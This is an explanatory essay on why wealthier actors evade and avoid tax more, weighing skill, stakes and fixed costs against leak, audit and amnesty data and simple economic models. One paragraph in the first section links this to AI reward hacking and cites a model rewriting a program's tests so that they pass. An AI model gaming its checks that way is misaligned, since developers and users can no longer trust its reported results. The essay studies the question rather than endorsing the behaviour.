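# Why richer actors exploit rules more: skill, stakes or fixed costs, and what each explanation implies for AI

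## The pattern and the three explanations

Rule exploitation means gaining from the letter of a rule, or from its weak enforcement, against the rule's purpose. Suppose a town lets cars park free for two hours so that spaces turn over. A driver can exploit the rule by moving the car forward one space every two hours, which is allowed but defeats the purpose, or by wiping the warden's chalk mark off the tyre, which breaks the rule and relies on nobody noticing.

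Tax avoidance lowers a tax bill legally, as when a well-paid doctor moves her savings into the name of her lower-taxed husband. Tax evasion lowers it illegally, as when a plumber takes cash and leaves it off his return. Most of the evidence on who exploits rules concerns evasion, because tax offices hold records on nearly everybody and can check some of them.

In several kinds of tax data, richer people escape a larger share of what they owe. This is the wealth gradient. If one household dodges $500 of a $10,000 bill and a richer one dodges $250,000 of a $1 million bill, the first escapes 5% and the second 25%, so there is a gradient. If the richer household dodged $50,000 instead, it would keep a hundred times as much money as the first, but both would escape 5% and there would be no gradient.

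The three competing explanations are skill, stakes and fixed costs. Skill is the ability to find, understand and carry out an exploit, whether the actor has it or hires someone who does. For example, some travellers pay less because they know that two tickets, each covering half the journey, can cost less than one through ticket. Stakes are the amount an actor gains if the exploit succeeds. Many more people will cross a city to save $500 on a refrigerator than to save fifty cents on milk. A fixed cost is a cost of using an exploit that does not grow with the amount the exploit applies to. A warehouse club charges every member the same fee, so joining is worthwhile for a restaurant that buys a hundred cases of oil but not for a pensioner who buys one bottle.

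The stakes and fixed-cost explanations are easy to confuse. Under the stakes explanation, richer actors exploit a rule more because they gain more from it, even when there is no fixed cost. Under the fixed-cost explanation, that cost keeps smaller actors out, and without it they would exploit the rule proportionally as much as richer actors do.

### Leaked bank records from Scandinavia

The steepest gradient on record comes from stolen bank files. In 2007 Hervé Falciani, a systems engineer at HSBC's private bank in Switzerland, copied the files of its 30,412 clients and gave them to the French government, which shared them with other countries. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019) worked with the tax authorities of Norway, Sweden and Denmark to match 520 client households to official records of income and wealth. Investigators in Denmark and Norway found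 that 90 to 95% of the account holders there had not declared their accounts.

The three economists added 165 Norwegians and Swedes who owned shell companies in the Panama Papers, the leaked files of the law firm Mossack Fonseca, and 8,233 households that had confessed to hidden assets in tax amnesties. The HSBC leak is the best of the three samples for this purpose, because no inspector chose the people in it and the great majority of them were evading tax. People choose whether to join an amnesty, and moderately rich evaders came forward slightly more readily than the richest.

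Adoption is whether a household uses an exploit at all, and intensity is the share of its wealth or income that it then applies the exploit to. Adoption rose steeply with wealth. Among households between the 99th and 99.5th percentiles of wealth, which had $2 million to $3 million each, 0.07% had a hidden HSBC account. Among the richest 0.01%, which had more than $44.5 million each, 0.94% did, about thirteen times the share. In the amnesty records, the share rose from 2.8% to 13.8% between the same two groups.

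Richer evaders did not hide a larger share of their wealth. HSBC evaders kept around 40% of their wealth at the bank, and the averages for different wealth groups range from 35% to 47% with no trend. These averages are rough because they rest on the 300 households whose balances the files show, but amnesty participants had also hidden close to a third of their wealth at every wealth level.

The headline estimate, that the richest 0.01% evade about 25% of their taxes, is a step beyond the leak. A short calculation by the authors shows where it comes from:

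- About 1% of the richest households hid money at HSBC Switzerland, which managed roughly 2% of the world's offshore wealth.
- If other banks had similar clients, and nobody used two banks, then about 50% of the richest households hid money somewhere.
- Each hid about 40% of its wealth, so the group as a whole hid about 20%.
- Nearly all income at that level comes from wealth, so a similar share of tax goes missing.

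The full version starts from central-bank statistics on deposits in tax havens and assumes a 4.5% return on hidden assets. It estimates 25% for the top 0.01% and 0.6% for the whole population. Plausible changes to the assumptions put the figure for the top 0.01% between 20 and 30%. Counting only money in Switzerland lowers it to 12%, and assuming that Scandinavians hide as much as the world average raises it to 40%.

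Alstadsæter and colleagues also used 18,985 random audits by the Danish tax authority, which found less than 5% of taxes missing in every wealth group. Danish examiners pass any suspected offshore case to a special unit whose findings are not in the audit study, so the audits cover other kinds of evasion but not the kind in the leak. There are also too few audits to split the richest 0.5% any further, and they surely miss some cash work lower down, which is why Alstadsæter and colleagues call the slope of the gradient uncertain. Even so, the 12% case is well above what auditors found in any wealth group. Most Scandinavians live on wages and pensions that someone else reports to the tax office, so it is hard to see where a large amount of hidden evasion in the middle would come from.

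### Audits in the United States

Taken at face value, American audits show the opposite pattern. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2023) pooled data on 105,167 taxpayers from the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) random audits for 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that taxpayers had failed to report 4 to 5% of their true income through most of the income distribution, but under 1% in the top 0.01%.

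Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two IRS employees, think the auditors were looking in the wrong places. Their evidence comes from a revision under the same title. Random auditors had checked the offshore accounts of 98 people who later confessed to hidden ones, and had flagged fewer than five of them. The IRS also demanded an extra $967 million a year in tax from the top 0.01% after its ordinary audits, which target suspicious returns. Even if every unaudited member of that group were honest, this would be 1.2% of the tax the group owed, while the random audits imply that it underpaid by less than 0.05%.

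Private businesses are the larger gap. Many rich Americans own partnerships or S corporations. These "pass-through" firms pay no corporate income tax, and their profits go on the owners' tax returns. Auditors who examined an owner seldom checked the firm's books. When the IRS audited a random sample of 4,515 S corporations for 2003 and 2004, it found that they had not reported 19.5% of their net income.

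So the researchers add estimates of offshore and pass-through evasion to the audit figures. They also use the IRS's method for estimating other evasion that auditors miss. It compares examiners and estimates how much more they would have found if the most thorough had handled every case. After both corrections, unreported income in the 2023 version is about 10% of income for the bottom 90% and 16% for the top 1%. Offshore and pass-through evasion that random audits miss accounts for 6 of those 16 points.

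The 2025 version gives a low, a benchmark and a high case for the offshore and pass-through part. The share of the top 1%'s true income that goes unreported in each case is as follows.

| Estimate for the top 1%, 2006–2013 | Before the IRS's correction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits only | 2.3% | 12.4% |
| Plus offshore and pass-through evasion, low case | 5.6% | 14.1% |
| Plus the same, benchmark | 9.2% | 17.1% |
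| Plus the same, high case | 14.9% | 21.8% |

In the low case, before the IRS's correction, the top 1% under-report at about the same rate as everyone else, so there is no gradient to explain. The rate also falls at the highest incomes, from the top 0.5% upward in the low case and within the top 0.1% in the benchmark. Guyton and colleagues conclude that the rate rises to 16% at the 99th percentile and beyond that "remains constant or falls".

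The IRS's correction is a weak point too. The method treats 10.7% of income across the whole population as unreported, and the correction supplies 6.9 percentage points of that. Nobody observes which taxpayers that money belongs to, and assigning it differently changes the estimated rate in the top 0.1% by about ten points. In 2019 Alstadsæter and colleagues wrote that this scaling-up "rests on weak foundations". The economist Gabriel Zucman co-wrote both that paper and the American study that relies on the correction.

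Counts of who uses a particular scheme depend on far fewer assumptions, and they do rise with income. Nearly 7% of taxpayers in the top 0.01% appear on the American lists of likely offshore evaders. Participation in two schemes that work through pass-through firms also rises sharply with income, even within the top 1%. In one, a business owner pays deductible "insurance premiums" to an offshore insurer the owner also controls. In the other, investors jointly give up the development rights on a piece of land and deduct an inflated value as a charitable gift. The lists are incomplete because they include only people who came forward, but adoption rises with wealth in both the American and the Scandinavian counts.

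Some of this could be classed as either evasion or avoidance. Taxpayers in the top 0.01% dispute more than half of the extra tax that auditors recommend, measured in dollars, compared with 10 to 20% for those in the bottom 90%. The American study counts the disputed amounts as tax owed, and it includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate underpayment.

### The dispute over evasion at the top

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter spread unreported income much more evenly than Zucman and his co-authors Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez do. Their dispute is about inequality, and evasion affects it because each team has to decide whose income went unreported. According to Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*, Piketty's team finds that the top 1%'s share of income after taxes and transfers rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019, while Auten and Splinter find a rise from 8% to 9%.

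Auten and Splinter attribute about 18% of all unreported income to the top 1%, while Guyton and colleagues attribute between 21.9% and 39.4%. The top 1% earned roughly 20% of taxable income in those years, so they under-reported slightly less than average if their share was 18%, about average if it was 21.9%, and at nearly twice the average rate if it was 39.4%. Whether the United States has a gradient by this measure therefore depends on which allocation is right.

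Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020) reprints an abstract in which Splinter defends his allocation on the grounds that it conforms with special audit studies. He and Auten also charged an early draft of the American study with an "inherent upward bias". Reck, Risch and Zucman replied in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (2021) that the charge did not undermine their basic point, which is that random audits alone cannot measure evasion at the top. Iselin and Reck (2024) then identified Auten and Splinter's key assumption, that auditors detect evasion as well in the top 1% as in the bottom 99%. The assumption matters because two-thirds of estimated under-reporting never shows up in audit data. For offshore accounts it is very hard to believe, given how few of the 98 confessed account holders the auditors had caught.

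In the latest paper in the dispute, *Income Inequality in the United States* (August 2026), Piketty, Saez and Zucman put the top 1%'s share of unreported income in 2019 at 28.3% by their own method and 11.4% by Auten and Splinter's. They count how much the top 1%'s income grows when unreported income is added, which gives a lower figure than a plain share. Their 28.3% also rests on an assumption, that unreported business income is distributed like reported business income of the same type. They say that evasion explains only 5% of the gap between the two teams' inequality trends and that legally untaxed business income explains far more. The dispute over inequality is now largely about things other than evasion, and how much the top 1% evades remains an open question.

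Iselin and Reck argue in a later paper, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Iselin and Reck*, that the top 1% plausibly understate pass-through income at between 0.3 and 1.0 times the rate of everyone else. Reck also co-wrote the American study, whose benchmark already uses equal rates for the two groups. So in that benchmark, much of the gap between the top 1% and the rest comes from the kind of income people have. In the bottom 99%, about 90% of income is wages and pensions, which employers and pension funds report to the IRS. In the top 0.01%, about two-thirds comes from private businesses, capital gains and other sources that are harder to check. Rich business owners may understate more profit than poor ones simply because they have more of it, without being more inclined to cheat on each dollar.

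### Why the pattern fits all three explanations

If a household with $2 million hid 40% of its wealth abroad, it would save about $18,000 a year in tax, while a household with $50 million would save about $441,000 by doing the same, so the richer household has more at stake. These figures use the 4.5% return that Alstadsæter and colleagues assume and the 49% tax rate they calculate for the very richest. The richer household can also draw on more skill, since it can hire a better lawyer and may have learned its way around company law while making the money. And if the arrangement has a fixed cost of $30,000 a year, only the richer household comes out ahead. All three explanations predict that the $50 million household hides its money and the $2 million household does not.

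More data ranking people by wealth would not separate the three explanations, because such a ranking also ranks people by all three factors at once, and in the United States by the type of income they receive. Telling the explanations apart takes cases in which one factor changes while the others stay the same, such as people of equal wealth with different advisers, a larger gain from an exploit that costs nothing to set up, or a fee that falls for everybody. Researchers who measured the gradient disagree about its cause. Guyton and colleagues favour a fixed cost of concealment, while Alstadsæter and colleagues doubt that a simple fixed cost can be enough and point to the banks that sell secrecy to the very rich.

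The explanation matters to AI researchers because some people reason that, since sophisticated people game rules more, more capable AI systems will game their rewards more. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding them for good results, and a system sometimes earns the reward in a way its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model trained to fix a program so that it passes its tests may rewrite the tests. If richer actors exploit rules more because they are more skilled, the inference has some support, since capability in a model is close to skill in a person. If they do so because they have more at stake, the human evidence tells us little about capability, because a model does not get rich by passing a test and the pressure on it to score well comes from its training. If fixed costs are the reason, the inference depends on what the equivalent of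 those costs is for a model and whether greater capability reduces it.

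## A model that separates the three

A simple model of one taxpayer's decision shows the effect of each factor alone, because one factor can vary while the others stay fixed.

### Evasion as a gamble

In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo described tax evasion as a gamble against the tax office, and much of the later theory builds on theirs. A taxpayer earns an income y and chooses an amount e to hide. If nobody notices, she keeps the tax she should have paid on it. If the tax office catches her, she pays that tax and a fine on top. Write τ for the tax rate, p for the chance that she gets caught, and θ for the fine as a multiple of the evaded tax. She picks the e that makes this expression as large as possible:

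(1 − p) · u( (1 − τ)y + τe ) + p · u( (1 − τ)y − τθe )

The large brackets contain the money she has left in the lucky case and in the unlucky one. The function u gives the value she places on that money. Each extra dollar adds a little less value than the one before, so a loss hurts her more than an equal gain pleases her, which makes her risk-averse. Guyton and colleagues use this version, with a fine proportional to the evaded tax, as in a 1974 paper by Shlomo Yitzhaki.

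The first dollar she hides saves her τ with probability 1 − p and costs her τθ with probability p. So she hides something whenever 1 − p is larger than pθ, however cautious she is. As she hides more, the gap between the two outcomes grows, and at some point the next dollar is no longer worth the risk.

Whether a richer taxpayer reaches that point at a larger share of her income depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how much she dislikes risking a given share of what she has. If that aversion is constant, she feels the same about a gamble that could raise or lower her spending by a fifth whether she lives on $50,000 or $5 million.

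Suppose the tax rate is 50%, the chance of getting caught is 40%, and the fine equals the evaded tax. Take a taxpayer with logarithmic utility, the simplest case of constant relative risk aversion. With an income of $100,000 she does best to hide $20,000, which leaves her $60,000 if she gets away with it and $40,000 if she doesn't. With an income of $10 million she does best to hide $2 million, and ends up with $6 million or $4 million. For this kind of taxpayer the general formula for the share hidden is

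e/y = [(1 − τ)/τ] × [1 − p(1 + θ)]/θ

and y does not appear on the right-hand side. The second taxpayer has a hundred times as much to gain and hides a hundred times as much, but both hide 20%. Larger stakes alone have raised the amount hidden and left the share where it was, so they have produced no wealth gradient.

(The 40% chance keeps the arithmetic simple and is far above real audit rates. With a 30% tax and a 1% chance of getting caught, the formula gives more than 100%, meaning that she would hide everything. Most people don't, partly because employers and banks report most of their income for them.)

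### How larger stakes could still matter

The result changes with the taxpayer's attitude to risk. The share of income hidden rises with income if relative risk aversion falls as income rises, and falls if relative risk aversion rises. In a more extreme case, constant *absolute* risk aversion, a person feels the same about a $20,000 gamble at any level of wealth, so she hides the same number of dollars whatever she earns, and the share she hides shrinks towards zero as she gets richer.

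So in this model the stakes explanation depends on preferences. The rich must be willing to gamble a larger share of their income than other people, not just more dollars. This is plausible, since Guyton and colleagues expect relative risk aversion to be constant or falling towards the top of the income distribution, and falling would be enough. But it has to be shown separately, because it doesn't follow from a millionaire having more to gain.

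Stakes can also be larger because each hidden dollar saves more tax. But in the model, raising the tax rate in the example from 50% to 60% reduces the share hidden from 20% to about 13%. The fine rises in step with the tax, so the odds of the gamble are no better, and the taxpayer has less left after tax and becomes more careful. This is hard to reconcile with evidence that higher rates go with more evasion. Bayer (2004) points out in *Moral constraints and the evasion of income tax* that the early models could not convincingly explain why evasion rises with both income and tax rates. Bayer's own model assumes that taxpayers are neutral towards risk, so risk aversion no longer limits evasion.

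Seim (2012), in *Real or Evasion Responses to the Wealth Tax?*, also does without risk aversion. The subject is the annual wealth tax that Sweden levied until 2007, and taxpayers in this model face a cost of hiding wealth that climbs steeply as they hide a larger share of it. The best amount to hide is

e = (τ/P)^γ × s

where s is true wealth, P stands for the penalties and legal costs, and γ measures how strongly evasion responds to the tax rate. If γ is 1 and P is ten times the tax rate, everybody hides 10% of their wealth, from the smallest fortune to the largest. Doubling the tax rate now doubles the share, which is the opposite of what happens in the gamble. The two models therefore disagree about the effect of a higher rate, but in both a larger fortune alone leaves the share unchanged.

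### Paying to be harder to catch

Guyton and colleagues add one option to the gamble. The taxpayer can pay a fixed cost κ, which is the same at any income, to lower the chance that she gets caught. Write a = 1 if she pays and a = 0 if she doesn't. Her money comes to N if nobody notices and to C if the tax office catches her:

N = (1 − τ)y − κa + τe

C = (1 − τ)y − κa − τθe

She now chooses both e and a to maximize

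p(a) · u(C) + (1 − p(a)) · u(N)

where p(1) is smaller than p(0). She loses κ whether or not the tax office catches her. Paying might mean moving money offshore or routing it through a chain of partnerships, which auditors seldom untangle. It might also mean buying a legal opinion for a position that could be either avoidance or evasion. In that case p is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that she loses the legal dispute afterwards, so the same algebra covers both halves of rule exploitation.

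Suppose the taxpayer can pay $30,000 a year to cut her chance of getting caught from 40% to 30%. With logarithmic utility, the lower chance is worth about 6% of her after-tax income, whatever she earns. At an income of $100,000, she keeps $50,000 after tax, so the lower chance is worth about $3,000, far less than the fee. At about $1 million, she keeps $500,000 and the lower chance is worth about $30,000, which just covers the fee. At higher incomes, it is worth more than the fee.

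Below $1 million she hides 20% of her income. Just above it she hides about 38%, because the scheme makes hiding income less risky, and the share rises slowly towards 40% as the fee becomes trivial. The rich therefore evade a larger share of their tax than everyone else, although all the taxpayers in the example have the same attitude to risk and the same access to the scheme. Among those who pay the fee, the share of income hidden is almost constant. Alstadsæter and colleagues found the same pattern in the Scandinavian bank leak.

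The general result holds for other kinds of taxpayer too. The proof splits the effect of paying into the harm the fee would do if the taxpayer already had the lower chance of getting caught, and the benefit of that lower chance if it were free. As income grows, the harm becomes trivial but the benefit does not, so above some income, paying is always better.

The model assumes that as a taxpayer's income grows without limit, the share she would like to hide at the lower chance of getting caught approaches a positive number. Constant or falling relative risk aversion guarantees this. (The main text of the 2025 version says rising instead of falling, but the lemma in its appendix shows that falling is correct.) The assumption fails under constant absolute risk aversion, where a billionaire who only ever wants to hide $20,000 has no reason to spend $30,000 on hiding it better. It also fails if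 punishment is so harsh and detection so likely that nobody at high incomes wants to evade. Guyton and colleagues reply that courts rarely impose penalties like prison, and that concealment is widespread at the top. The second reply relies on the same fact the model is meant to explain. The model therefore shows that a fixed cost could produce a wealth gradient, but the reply is not separate evidence that one did.

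Their theorem also leaves open what happens below the cutoff. Simulations suggest but do not prove that there is a single threshold when relative risk aversion is constant. Some concealment is also cheap enough for anyone. For example, self-employed people at all income levels take payment in cash.

### Why more audits can mean more concealment

Guyton and colleagues also prove that more ordinary audits, which catch simple evasion but miss sophisticated evasion, lead some taxpayers to switch to concealed evasion. The extra audits make unconcealed evasion riskier but leave concealed evasion as safe as before. Suppose the chance of catching an unconcealed evader in the example rises from 40% to 45%. A taxpayer with an income of $500,000 then hides 10% of it instead of 20%, as intended. But the income at which the $30,000 fee for concealment pays off falls from about $1 million to about $810,000,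 so a taxpayer with an income of $900,000 now pays the fee and hides 37% instead of 20%.

Concealment might also concentrate at the top because the IRS audits very high earners more often than others. Richer people's greater use of offshore accounts could therefore come partly from differences in enforcement, even if the fixed cost is small. Better audits do not fully solve the problem, because they increase the reward for a more elaborate form of concealment, if one exists.

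The same algebra shows how random audits can make evasion appear to fall with income when it actually rises. Suppose auditors find half of unconcealed evasion and a twentieth of concealed evasion. In the original example, they would find that people below $1 million hide 10% of their income and people above it hide 2%, when the true figures are 20% and nearly 40%.

### Three places for skill

The expression above has no separate term for skill. *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution*, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's plain-language account of the research, explains the concentration by noting that concealment is costly and takes a lot of financial sophistication, and that high-income people can save huge amounts of tax with little risk. Those reasons include fixed costs, skill and stakes.

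A simpler example makes it easier to see where skill belongs. Take a legal scheme, so that nobody has to worry about getting caught. It shelters 20% of a person's income from a 30% tax, costs 1% of income to run and $50,000 to set up. Each dollar of income saves 6 cents in tax and costs 1 cent to run, which leaves 5 cents. Fifty thousand dollars divided by 5 cents is one million, so the scheme pays for people who earn more than $1,000,000. In general the threshold is

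set-up cost ÷ (share sheltered × tax rate − running cost)

and the next table shows how far it moves when one part changes.

| Version of the scheme | Saving per dollar of income | Pays above |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 5 cents | $1,000,000 |
| Set-up cost halved to $25,000 | 5 cents | $500,000 |
| No running cost | 6 cents | about $833,000 |
| Shelters 30% of income | 8 cents | $625,000 |
| Tax rate of 60% | 11 cents | about $455,000 |

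Skill could be behind any of the three middle changes. Someone who understands company law needs less of a lawyer's time to set up the scheme, a good bookkeeper lowers the running cost, and a clever adviser finds a way to shelter more income. The last row is a change in stakes, since each sheltered dollar saves twice as much tax. If a researcher sees only that people on $700,000 have started using the scheme, any of these changes except the lower running cost could explain it.

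The two kinds of skill have different effects on people who already used the scheme. A person with an income of $10 million saves $450,000 a year after costs. Halving the set-up cost raises that by $25,000, which she would hardly notice, while sheltering 30% of her income raises it by $300,000. So skill that only makes a scheme cheaper to start matters most to people near the threshold, and skill that makes it work better matters most to the very rich. Only the second kind changes intensity.

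Seim models skill as a lower fixed cost, this time in a person's own attention. Taxpayers respond to the tax only if taking it into account would make them better off by more than this cost. The cost is lower for people with higher cognitive ability, so they should bunch more at the point where the tax begins, and in the Swedish data they do. Skill therefore works through the fixed cost in this model, rather than competing with it as an explanation. The two overlap even more when people hire an adviser, because the adviser's fee is both a fixed cost and a purchase of skill.

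Without the $50,000 setup cost, the scheme would save 5 cents on every dollar at every income, so everybody should use it. Larger stakes would then explain why the rich save more dollars but not why they are more likely to take part. Everyday examples of stakes often include a fixed cost. People will cross a city for a cheaper refrigerator but not for cheaper milk because the trip takes an hour. Progressive tax rates are an exception. A 1% running cost is worth paying only if the tax rate is above 5%, so low earners could be kept out of the scheme even if setup were free.

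The $1,000,000 threshold assumes that the scheme has to pay for itself in a single year. If it lasts ten years, the set-up cost comes to $5,000 a year, ignoring interest, and the threshold drops to $100,000. A one-off fee therefore has to be very large to keep moderately rich people out for long. Fixed costs that recur every year, such as an annual legal opinion, can better explain a lasting gradient.

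### Why no percentage belongs to each cause

Even with perfect data, the difference between rich and poor usually can't be divided into shares, such as 40% for skill, 35% for stakes and 25% for fixed costs, because the causes multiply each other.

Suppose an actor's gain from a loophole is skill times stakes, where stakes are the money involved and skill is the percentage of it that the actor saves. An unskilled actor with $1 million saves 1%, or $10,000. A skilled actor with $10 million saves 5%, or $500,000, which is $490,000 more. Giving the first actor the second one's skill would add $40,000, and giving the first actor the second one's money would add $90,000. The remaining $360,000 appears only when the actor has both, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

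An analyst can still produce percentages, but they depend on the order of the steps. If the analyst raises skill first and money second, skill accounts for $40,000, or 8% of the difference. If money is raised first, skill accounts for $400,000, or 82%. Averaging the two orders gives skill 45%, but this is only a convention, though a reasonable one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and gives skill 41%, but this measures how much skill contributes to the second actor's gain being fifty times the first's, not to the dollar difference.

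Thresholds make this worse. In the sheltering scheme, a person with $400,000 stays out if only the set-up cost halves, because the threshold is then $500,000. She also stays out if the only change is that the scheme can shelter 30% of income, because the threshold is then $625,000. If both happen, the threshold is $312,500 and she joins, so her response is due entirely to the combination.

We can calculate the effect of changing one factor from a stated starting point. If the skilled actor with $10 million lost her skill, she would save $400,000 less, and if she lost all but $1 million of her money, she would save $450,000 less. Both statements are true even though the two sums add up to $850,000, far more than the $490,000 difference. A policymaker deciding whether to regulate advisers or close the loophole for large fortunes needs to know these effects rather than each factor's share of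 the total.

### What each explanation predicts

An observable change can distinguish the explanations if they make different predictions about it. Each column of the table assumes that only one explanation is at work. The stakes column uses the version of that explanation that could produce a gradient, in which people respond more than proportionally to what they stand to gain.

| What to look at | Skill | Stakes | Fixed cost |
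|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Rises with ability; flat with wealth among equally able people | Rises gradually with the gain, even for exploits that are free to set up | Jumps where the gain covers the cost |
| Intensity among users | Higher for abler users if skill makes the exploit work better | Rises with the gain | Flat or nearly so |
| After a windfall | No change if winners rely on their own ability | Users and non-users both exploit more | Some non-users start; existing users keep about the same share |
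| After a cut in the scheme's set-up price | Little change, unless the price is what buys the skill | Little change | Smaller actors start |
| People of unequal ability, same gain | The abler exploit more | No difference | No difference if they face the same cost |

In real data, the jump in the fixed-cost column would look more like a slope, because lawyers' fees vary by client and some people mind the paperwork more than others. A smooth rise in adoption is therefore weak evidence against a fixed cost. A flat share among users is a better sign of a fixed cost, but constant relative risk aversion would also keep the share flat, regardless of why those people became users.

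A windfall such as a lottery prize does not change the winner's own ability, so if winners start to exploit rules more, their own skill cannot be the whole explanation. A winner who spends part of the money on an adviser does gain hired skill, however. A larger fortune also raises the gain from a scheme and makes its fixed cost easier to bear. If someone's income rises from $800,000 to $1.2 million, she crosses the threshold for the sheltering scheme, and a researcher who sees only that she joined cannot tell which change mattered. Exploits that cost nothing to set up, such as leaving a cash payment off a return, help separate the two, because only the stakes explanation predicts a response there.

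A price cut is the cleaner test of fixed costs against stakes, because the amount each person could save before fees stays the same, but it separates fixed costs from skill less well. If an adviser starts selling a standard version of a scheme for a tenth of the old fee, small clients get a lower fixed cost and expert help at once. Comparing people of unequal ability who face the same gain has a similar weakness. It can rule out stakes as the cause of a difference, but in a model like Seim's the abler person acts because her fixed cost is lower, so the comparison would show that ability matters without showing how.

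## Fixed costs, and sellers who choose their clients

If a fixed cost keeps smaller actors out, adoption should rise with wealth while intensity stays flat. The Scandinavian records show this pattern throughout the richest 1%. The table gives Alstadsæter and colleagues' figures for the HSBC leak and the tax amnesties.

| Position in the wealth ranking | Had a hidden HSBC account | Share of wealth these households hid there | Confessed in an amnesty | Share of wealth these households had hidden |
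|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th to 99.5th percentile | 0.07% | 42% | 2.8% | 31% |
| 99.5th to 99.9th | 0.19% | 47% | 4.3% | 31% |
| 99.9th to 99.95th | 0.38% | 36% | 8.2% | 31% |
| 99.95th to 99.99th | 0.66% | 37% | 11.5% | 33% |
| Top 0.01% | 0.94% | 39% | 13.8% | 26% |

(The last column covers Norway only, because the Swedish records do not show how much people confessed to.)

The flat share counts against the version of the stakes explanation in which richer people risk a larger part of their wealth. The rise in adoption fits a fixed cost only if that cost differs enormously between households. A single fee would produce a jump at one level of wealth, but adoption in the table climbs steadily from $2 million to beyond $44.5 million.

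A fixed cost would also have to be very high to explain why some of the richest people hide nothing. By the rough calculation in the first section, about half of the richest 0.01% hid no money. A household at the bottom of that group could have saved around $390,000 a year in tax by hiding 40% of its wealth. Legal fees for setting up a foreign company are lower than that, so honesty or fear is a likelier reason that these households stayed out.

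### Two schemes sold ready-made

The first section described two American schemes that promoters sell as packages. In micro-captive insurance, a business owner secretly pays himself through an offshore insurer. Syndicated conservation easements rely on overvalued gifts of development rights. The IRS ordered people who had used either scheme to report it on a special form, and Guyton and colleagues collected the first forms that taxpayers filed for 2017 to 2020. They counted 12,874 S corporation owners who had used micro-captives and 26,117 people who had used the easements. The easement count includes only people who claimed a charitable deduction and owned at least 0.01% of the business involved, because a small investor in a large fund may not know what the fund does.

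Participation in both schemes rises with income, but even at the very top only a few percent of people took part in either.

Company size matters as well. Among owners with very high incomes, nearly all micro-captive use comes from those whose S corporations are in the top tenth by assets. A fixed cost would produce this pattern. An offshore insurer presumably needs a licence, accounts and a manager however small the premiums are, so the scheme suits a company that can pay large ones. These same companies had looked compliant in random audits. Auditors found about 15% of income unreported at large S corporations through most of the owners' income distribution, but only about 5% when the owner was in the top 0.1%.

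Fixed costs are a harder explanation to apply to the syndicated easements, because a group of investors owns the land together and can split the bill for lawyers and valuers. That should bring in smaller investors and flatten the gradient, but participation still climbs within the top 1%. Perhaps the deduction is worth more to people in higher tax brackets, or promoters look for investors among the rich.

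The counts show only adoption. They do not show how much of their income participants sheltered, so they cannot confirm that intensity stays flat.

### Hiding money is cheap

Alstadsæter and colleagues reject a simple fixed cost as the explanation for their own gradient. They point out that creating a shell company costs a few hundred dollars and opening an offshore bank account costs even less. A household with $2 million could save about $18,000 a year, enough to recover the fee for a shell company within a week or two, so that fee could not have kept such a household out.

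A difference in risk doesn't explain the gap either. In 2006, offshore banks passed almost no information to foreign tax offices, so a household with $2 million could hide money as easily as one with $50 million, and both could feel confident that nobody would find out. Yet the richer household was many times more likely to do it. Under the standard theory of evasion, it should have been less likely, because tax offices audit the very rich more often than other people.

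### How a bank picks its clients

Alstadsæter and colleagues conclude that economists had focused too much on the people who buy secrecy and too little on the banks that sell it. In their account, a bank earns fees on the wealth it hides and faces penalties if a government catches it. Each new client brings in fees but also makes exposure more likely, for example because an employee has more names to leak.

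Suppose a bank charges 1% a year on hidden money and would lose $1 billion if it were caught. Suppose also that each extra client raises the yearly chance of that by one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how the bank would reason:

1. Each client costs the bank $100,000 a year in expected losses, however little he deposits.
2. A client with $50 million who hides 40% of it deposits $20 million and pays $200,000 in fees, so the bank gains $100,000.
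3. A client with $2 million who hides 40% of it deposits $800,000 and pays $8,000, so the bank loses $92,000.
4. The bank cannot solve this by charging the smaller client $100,000, because hiding the money saves him only about $18,000 in tax.
5. The bank therefore turns away anyone who would deposit less than $10 million.

A bank gives up little business by serving only the very rich, because this small group owns a large part of the world's wealth. Private banks often require a minimum amount of assets, such as $10 million or $20 million, and court rich prospects at invitation-only events.

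The HSBC leak only partly fits this explanation. Multiplying the adoption rates by the number of households in each wealth group suggests that only about 60 of the 520 households in the leak had more than $9.1 million. Most of the bank's Scandinavian clients would therefore have fallen short of a $10 million minimum. The very rich were far more likely to have an account, but they were a small part of the client list because there are so few of them. HSBC had advertised its services in most of the world's airports before the leak, so it may have been less selective than its rivals.

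The authors' other explanation is that many of the smaller clients date from an earlier period. Wealth was unusually evenly spread in the 1950s and 1960s, after war damage and nationalisations in Europe. With fewer enormous fortunes around, Swiss banks may have accepted people who were merely well off. In the model, greater inequality leads a bank to serve fewer, richer clients. Between 2006 and 2014, the number of clients at HSBC's Swiss bank fell by about two-thirds and the average account grew from $3.7 million to $6.6 million. The model predicts this, but there are other explanations. Governments had become better at finding hidden accounts and offered larger rewards to whistleblowers, and the leak must have scared some clients away.

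If sellers decide who can evade, penalties on sellers should reduce evasion more than penalties on taxpayers. But governments have been reluctant to impose the most severe penalties on large banks. Since 2009, 80 Swiss banks have admitted helping Americans evade tax, but by 2019 the United States had shut down only three, all fairly small. Credit Suisse kept its American banking licence after pleading guilty to a criminal conspiracy in 2014.

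### Are trust and legal risk fixed costs too?

A defender of the fixed-cost explanation can reply that the price of a shell company is the smallest part of the fixed cost. An evader also has to find out which banks will help, choose an adviser who won't cheat him, and keep the secret for decades. Relatives can expose it. In 2007 the mayor of Oslo was accused by his former son-in-law of hiding money in Swiss accounts, and he eventually resigned. *Tax evasion and tax avoidance* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this scandal may have helped persuade other Norwegians to confess.

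Some of these costs are fixed. Learning how offshore banking works takes about as long for $2 million as for $50 million, and so does finding an adviser to trust. Legal risk mostly grows with the amount hidden. In Norway the penalty can reach 60% of the evaded tax, and the longest prison sentences, of up to six years, are for the most serious cases. Disgrace probably hurts a well-known businessman more than an unknown dentist. Risks like these would discourage the richest people most, whereas a fixed cost would discourage them least.

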